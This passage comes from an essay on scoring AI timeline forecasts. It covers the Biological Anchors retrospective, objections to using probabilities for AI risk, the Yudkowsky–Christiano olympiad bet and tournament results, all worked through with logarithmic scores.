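| Each of the next 10,000 years | 1% |

Choosing one of these rows requires an opinion about AGI, because ignorance alone doesn't favor any of them. Humbali's opinion is that years are the natural unit and a few decades is the natural range. On a yes-or-no question, his rule can even lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the maximum is one bit, at 50%, so more entropy would mean a higher probability of early AGI.

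Doubting a model is still a good reason to change a forecast. If a person's model gives AGI by some date a probability m, the person has a probability d that the model is worthless, and they would otherwise say f, then their forecast should be

(1 − d) · m + d · f.

If a model gives a probability of 60% but has a 30% chance of being worthless, the adjusted forecast depends on the fallback, the probability one would use without the model. A fallback of 20% lowers the forecast to 48%, while a fallback of 90% raises it to 69%. The choice of fallback therefore needs its own justification. Humbali avoids justifying his dates by insisting that they are "the base rate" that everyone should fall back on. Yudkowsky considers them one more guess, based on reasoning he had rejected. He did push his own dates back a little, because he had noticed that events usually took longer than he expected. He was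 correcting for an error in a known direction, and Humbali's all-purpose "what if you're wrong?" can't justify such a correction because it doesn't identify a direction.

Humbali and Open Philanthropy are separate characters in the dialogue. At the end, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether Yudkowsky thinks the organisation argues like Humbali. He replies, "Good heavens, no!" and explains that a person he had met recently prompted the argument. He objects to the report's method. He thinks that nobody knows how much computing power AGI will take, because the amount depends on discoveries that haven't happened yet, and that putting wide error bars around an irrelevant number doesn't make it relevant.

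Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that he found the report more useful for putting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character offers a version of this defence, asking whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit on the computing power needed. Yudkowsky answers that it does only if the design would work at all, and he suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that level.

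### The Biological Anchors forecast six years on

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so she took several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain does or the total done by all animal brains throughout evolution, and combined them in a weighted average. To estimate the date, she projected spending, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, meaning discoveries that let developers get the same result with less computation.

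Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the strangest part of this had held up best. The extreme guesses roughly cancelled out, and the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her figures implied. Growing by twelve powers of ten takes about 12 years at the actual rate, compared with about 22 at hers. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, he got a date of 2030 for AGI.

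Cotra's mistake is a little like Humbali's, although she gave reasons. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers can't work directly on a target that nobody has reached, and chose a halving time of two to three years. She also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. They would have been right, because progress was faster on hard problems than on easy ones. But her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the gap, measured in logarithms, since even the unadjusted study implied an improvement of about 70% a year.

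Her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date that Alexander regards as current as of 2026. If AGI does arrive by then, a yes-or-no forecast of under 10% will score worse than −3.3 bits. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This appeal to uncertainty works because it identifies which numbers are uncertain, so their effect on the forecast can be calculated. Using distributions would have moved more of the probability to early dates.

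Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that progress would be smooth, measurable and driven by computing power. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning took until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought either way. Alexander calls that "basically on the mark". He also gives some credit to the blogger Nostalgebraist for noticing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

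These verdicts are provisional because AGI hadn't arrived when Alexander wrote. He compared an old forecast with newer forecasts and with the measured growth of the old forecast's inputs. The growth rates are solid evidence that Cotra's calculation went wrong, but they can't confirm the 2030 date, which still depends on the same biological guesses about how much computation is enough for AGI.

Alexander is harshest on critics who saw that the model could fail and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, a name he first used in 2023 against the economist Tyler Cowen. The fallacy is to reason from "nobody can be sure what will happen" to "things will probably be fine". These critics use doubt to argue for safety, much as Humbali used it to argue for a later date. But uncertainty about a forecast leaves room for worse outcomes as well as better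 ones.

Uncertainty doesn't make worse outcomes more likely either. A sceptic can point out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010, and that the computing power he expected arrived on schedule but human-level AI did not. His failed prediction is evidence about forecasts of this kind and a good reason to expect delays, but other evidence can outweigh it.

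### The case against numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that governments should trust a probability if it comes from a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid orbits. Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have neither basis. They are personal judgments, and a decimal point makes them look like measurements. Forecasters who did well on elections and wars haven't shown any skill at estimating this risk.

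The logarithmic score supports the appeal to uncertainty on one point, that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are hard to test. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe this century a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The second expert has done better by only 0.14 bits, after a wait of several decades. If it does happen, there may be no survivors to compare the scores.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss an older form of this objection, that unique events have no probabilities. One answer is that every event is unique in some respect, and which events count as similar depends on how one groups them. Next year's election is unique, for example, yet forecasters can get better at predicting elections. This weakens the claim that probabilities are meaningless for one-off events, but it doesn't make estimates for human extinction reliable, because nobody can practise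 on a few hundred similar questions first. It is much easier to make reliable forecasts about what AI will be able to do next year.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and they don't infer that AI is safe. Their advice is hard to fault where such policies exist. Where no such policy exists, a government still has to decide whether to spend the money or delay the product, and its decision will favour some estimates over others, just as the pundit's timetable did.

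*Communicating Effectively under Knightian Norms* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats the same dispute as a problem of communication. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't, and some people think it proper to quote probabilities only for measurable risks. When they decline to give one for an AI catastrophe, a listener who quotes probabilities for everything may think they mean "close to zero". Conversely, a rough "20%" can sound like the output of a tested model. This is a reason to be slower to accuse a particular person of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. "We can't know" may only be a refusal to quote a figure, and it becomes the fallacy when the speaker goes on to act as though the danger were small.

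A forecaster can meet much of this objection by giving a number and saying how easily it would change. Two people may both say 50%, one about a coin that looks fair and the other about AGI by 2035. The first would hardly change their estimate after ten more tosses, whereas the second might change theirs to 30% or 70% after reading one good paper. For AGI by 2030, somebody could say "20% today, with a two-in-three chance that I'll say 10% a year from now and a one-in-three chance that I'll say 40%". Weighted by their chances, the later figures average 20%, as the conservation of expected evidence requires. This forecast expresses as much doubt as Amodei's "could", and other people can check both the forecast and how far it changed.

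## AI forecasts that were scored

Few people who argue about the future of AI have published a probability that can now be checked against what happened. Yudkowsky did so in November 2021, in a long written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than he did. They disagreed about whether an AI would soon be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six problems in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

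### The olympiad bet

Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, then looked through old papers, noticed how often four solved problems had been enough for gold, and went up to 8%. In February 2022, he wrote down the terms of their bet, which involved no money, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI built before one of the olympiads up to 2025 could win gold within the time limits, and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit if none could.

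Those stakes come from the logarithmic score. If the event happens, 16% scores −2.6 bits and 8% scores −3.6, a difference of one bit. If it doesn't, the two men's probabilities of 84% and 92% for that outcome score −0.25 and −0.12. Christiano would probably win a little but could lose a lot, which is appropriate because he thought the event was less likely.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both scored 35 points out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and missing problem 6. Christiano had explained on a play-money prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, what he would accept. Developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, they couldn't make a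 hundred attempts and report the lucky one, and partly correct answers earned nothing. He would trust a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The market stood at 45% on 12 July and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a later comment on Christiano's post, it then resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". (Some saved copies of the market page say "N/A", but they date from before the 2025 olympiad.)

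So Yudkowsky won his bit, although the two men hadn't predicted quite the same event. Yudkowsky's forecast was that the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's was about an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano clarified on Manifold that he would have gone up to about 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time that year. Against 10%, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned him only two-thirds of a bit.

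Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

The second exception mattered in 2024. Problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Willison records that Google's systems also needed up to three days for some of the problems they solved. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. The forecast therefore resolved to no, and Christiano scored −0.06 bits. Yudkowsky never gave a number for it.

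Christiano's two scores shouldn't simply be added, because the events overlap. AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. His numbers imply a probability between 4% and 8% for that outcome, depending on how likely he thought an AI that solved the hardest problem was to win gold too. The pair of forecasts therefore scores between −4.6 and −3.6 bits.

### How much one bit should count

If two advisers start with equal weight, one bit means trusting the winner twice as much as the loser. Christiano first proposed that factor of two if he lost, and a factor of 1.1 in his own favour if he won. A commenter thought 1.05 and 1.005 would be more accurate, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them, while people really wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. He had never worked on automated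 theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

A second problem is that 8% and 16% are close together. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right. He would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits per bet. He would need about 67 independent bets like this one to expect to be ahead by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better bets. Yudkowsky had named several events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years before the world ends, but they couldn't find a clean disagreement of that kind that would be settled in time.

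Both of them could still learn something about AI from the result. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, conservation of expected evidence means a failure should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%. He also said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

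Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason to update even less. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. The five problems that the models solved had ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth was a 50, which he calls "brutal". AI had already solved a 30 in an American competition that spring, and AlphaProof had solved a 40 in 2024. The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models could solve harder problems than the old ones. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each model submitted one answer per problem and made no logical slips in five long proofs.

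Others were more impressed. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a post from that July, called the result "a big deal" because general-purpose language models had done it without tools, whereas Google had used specialised systems the year before. Epoch AI's objection is about the difficulty of the problems, so it doesn't really address this point. It also doesn't affect the bet, because Christiano had allowed for an AI winning gold on an easy set of problems. He had even thought that the most likely winner was a more traditional theorem prover in a year with a low medal cutoff.

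### The same question in a tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. One question asked when an AI would win olympiad gold. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts in the field gave it 8.6%.

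| Forecast of olympiad gold by 2025 | Probability | Score in bits, since it happened | Score if it hadn't | Total over ten such questions if one comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | −1.0 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.6 | −0.25 | −4.9 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | −3.5 | −0.13 | −4.7 |
| Christiano | 8% | −3.6 | −0.12 | −4.7 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −5.4 | −0.03 | −5.7 |

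Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten all of them. That doesn't justify saying 50% every time, because most things that well-informed people consider unlikely don't happen. When they don't, the person who says 50% loses a full bit while the others lose a quarter of a bit or less, as the last column shows. Always saying 50% beats always saying 8% only if more than about a quarter of the events happen. Yudkowsky's 16% also scores slightly worse than Christiano's 8% in the last column, so one success can't show which of them gave the better forecast.

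The tournament also had three questions about how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. With the olympiad included, the superforecasters' total score is −15 bits and the experts' is −9, which gives the experts a lead of 64 to 1. That ratio overstates their advantage because all four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models. Anyone who had already seen the first three would have raised their probability for the fourth.

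Experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more of technology in general. They did worse on climate technology, where their forecasts were too optimistic. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

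Of the 172 questions, 38 had been settled by mid-2025. On those, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules: that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well.

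The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserved more trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of long-term risk, so the people who worried most about AI forecast about as well as the rest. A more direct test is due in 2030, when the forecasters will be scored on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the experts will score more than three bits better than the superforecasters, and if he hasn't, they will score about an eighth of a bit worse.

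### Why Yudkowsky won't name a year

Yudkowsky has avoided giving even a median date for AGI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any numbers he gave would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and he thought talk of dates was bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

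This is in some tension with *Focus Your Uncertainty*, in which the novice also thinks probabilities are out of the question but has to divide the 100 minutes anyway. Yudkowsky accepts that the same holds for him. He says he must have some implicit distribution, and that he must be acting incoherently wherever he doesn't act as if he had one. So he disputes only whether saying the numbers aloud helps.

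His main defence is that dates are much harder to foresee than some outcomes. People correctly predicted aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and two years beforehand some still said they were fifty years away. He and Nate Soares make the same distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI, the institute he founded, announced for September 2025. They consider it a relatively easy call that someone will eventually build superhuman AI if nobody stops them, and that doing so with present methods would be disastrous. They consider the timing a hard call.

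The history supports Yudkowsky's view that dates are hard to predict, but a hard question calls for a wide distribution, which is still a forecast. Someone who spread AGI's arrival evenly over the next 50 years would score −5.6 bits if it came in any of them. That is a poor score, but it would beat that of a forecaster who put 99% on the wrong decade and spread the last 1% over the other forty years. Distinguishing dates from outcomes also doesn't support the outcomes Yudkowsky considers easy to predict, which need their own arguments.

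He did make one technical guess in the 2021 dialogue that didn't involve a date. He mostly suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a human brain and trained with the methods of the time, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level" and perform about as well as GPT-4 would. GPT-4 didn't come out until 2023, so in 2021 nobody knew how good it would be.

On the natural reading, Yudkowsky was wrong. By Pachocki's figures, OpenAI's models kept getting better at predicting text after GPT-4, and language models won the olympiad gold. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant the exact GPT architecture and training methods of 2021, and that developers have since made many changes, especially to the later stages of training. He didn't say how much change would make it a different method. If "mostly suspect" meant 70% and the guess counts as false, it scores −1.7 bits.

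Critics say that Yudkowsky has made too few forecasts like the olympiad one to boast about his record. In May 2022 a LessWrong user called Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession and takes credit whenever shares fall. Jotto999's post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, asks for forecasts that are published beforehand, unambiguous, numerical and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but he had not entered any numbers of his own. Jotto999 gave him credit for the olympiad bet and for an earlier one with the economist Bryan Caplan. A commenter objected that hardly anyone in the field has a proper record, which is true, but most people in the field don't claim to have out-forecast Metaculus.

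Jotto999 also argued that Yudkowsky's numbers would get better with practice. The tournament gives little reason to think that forecasters who do better on three-year questions are more likely to be right about extinction. Those questions are still worth answering, because forecasters can at least find out whether their stated probabilities are worse than their intuitions.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, from June 2022, lists dated predictions that Yudkowsky made when he was younger. In 1999 he predicted powerful nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and in 2001 he predicted that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make the breakthrough, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of it. By the essay's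 own account, it picks out bad predictions on purpose, and a complete list would look better. A list chosen that way can show that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident, but not how often. He was only about twenty when he made the first of these predictions, and his later reluctance to name dates is a reasonable response to them.

In December 2022, however, he did comment on timing, writing on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten", which would be in about 2028. The White House misread the same phrase, "fair chance", before the Bay of Pigs. In a later argument about Cotra's report, he said that "I don't know" was better than a lot of wrong calculation. Another participant replied that remarks like the one about kindergarten, together with his attacks on people who expected AGI around 2050, implied a median of about 2028 to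 2030. The participant argued that if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's explicit one. Nobody will be able to calculate the difference in bits, because he never published the probabilities.
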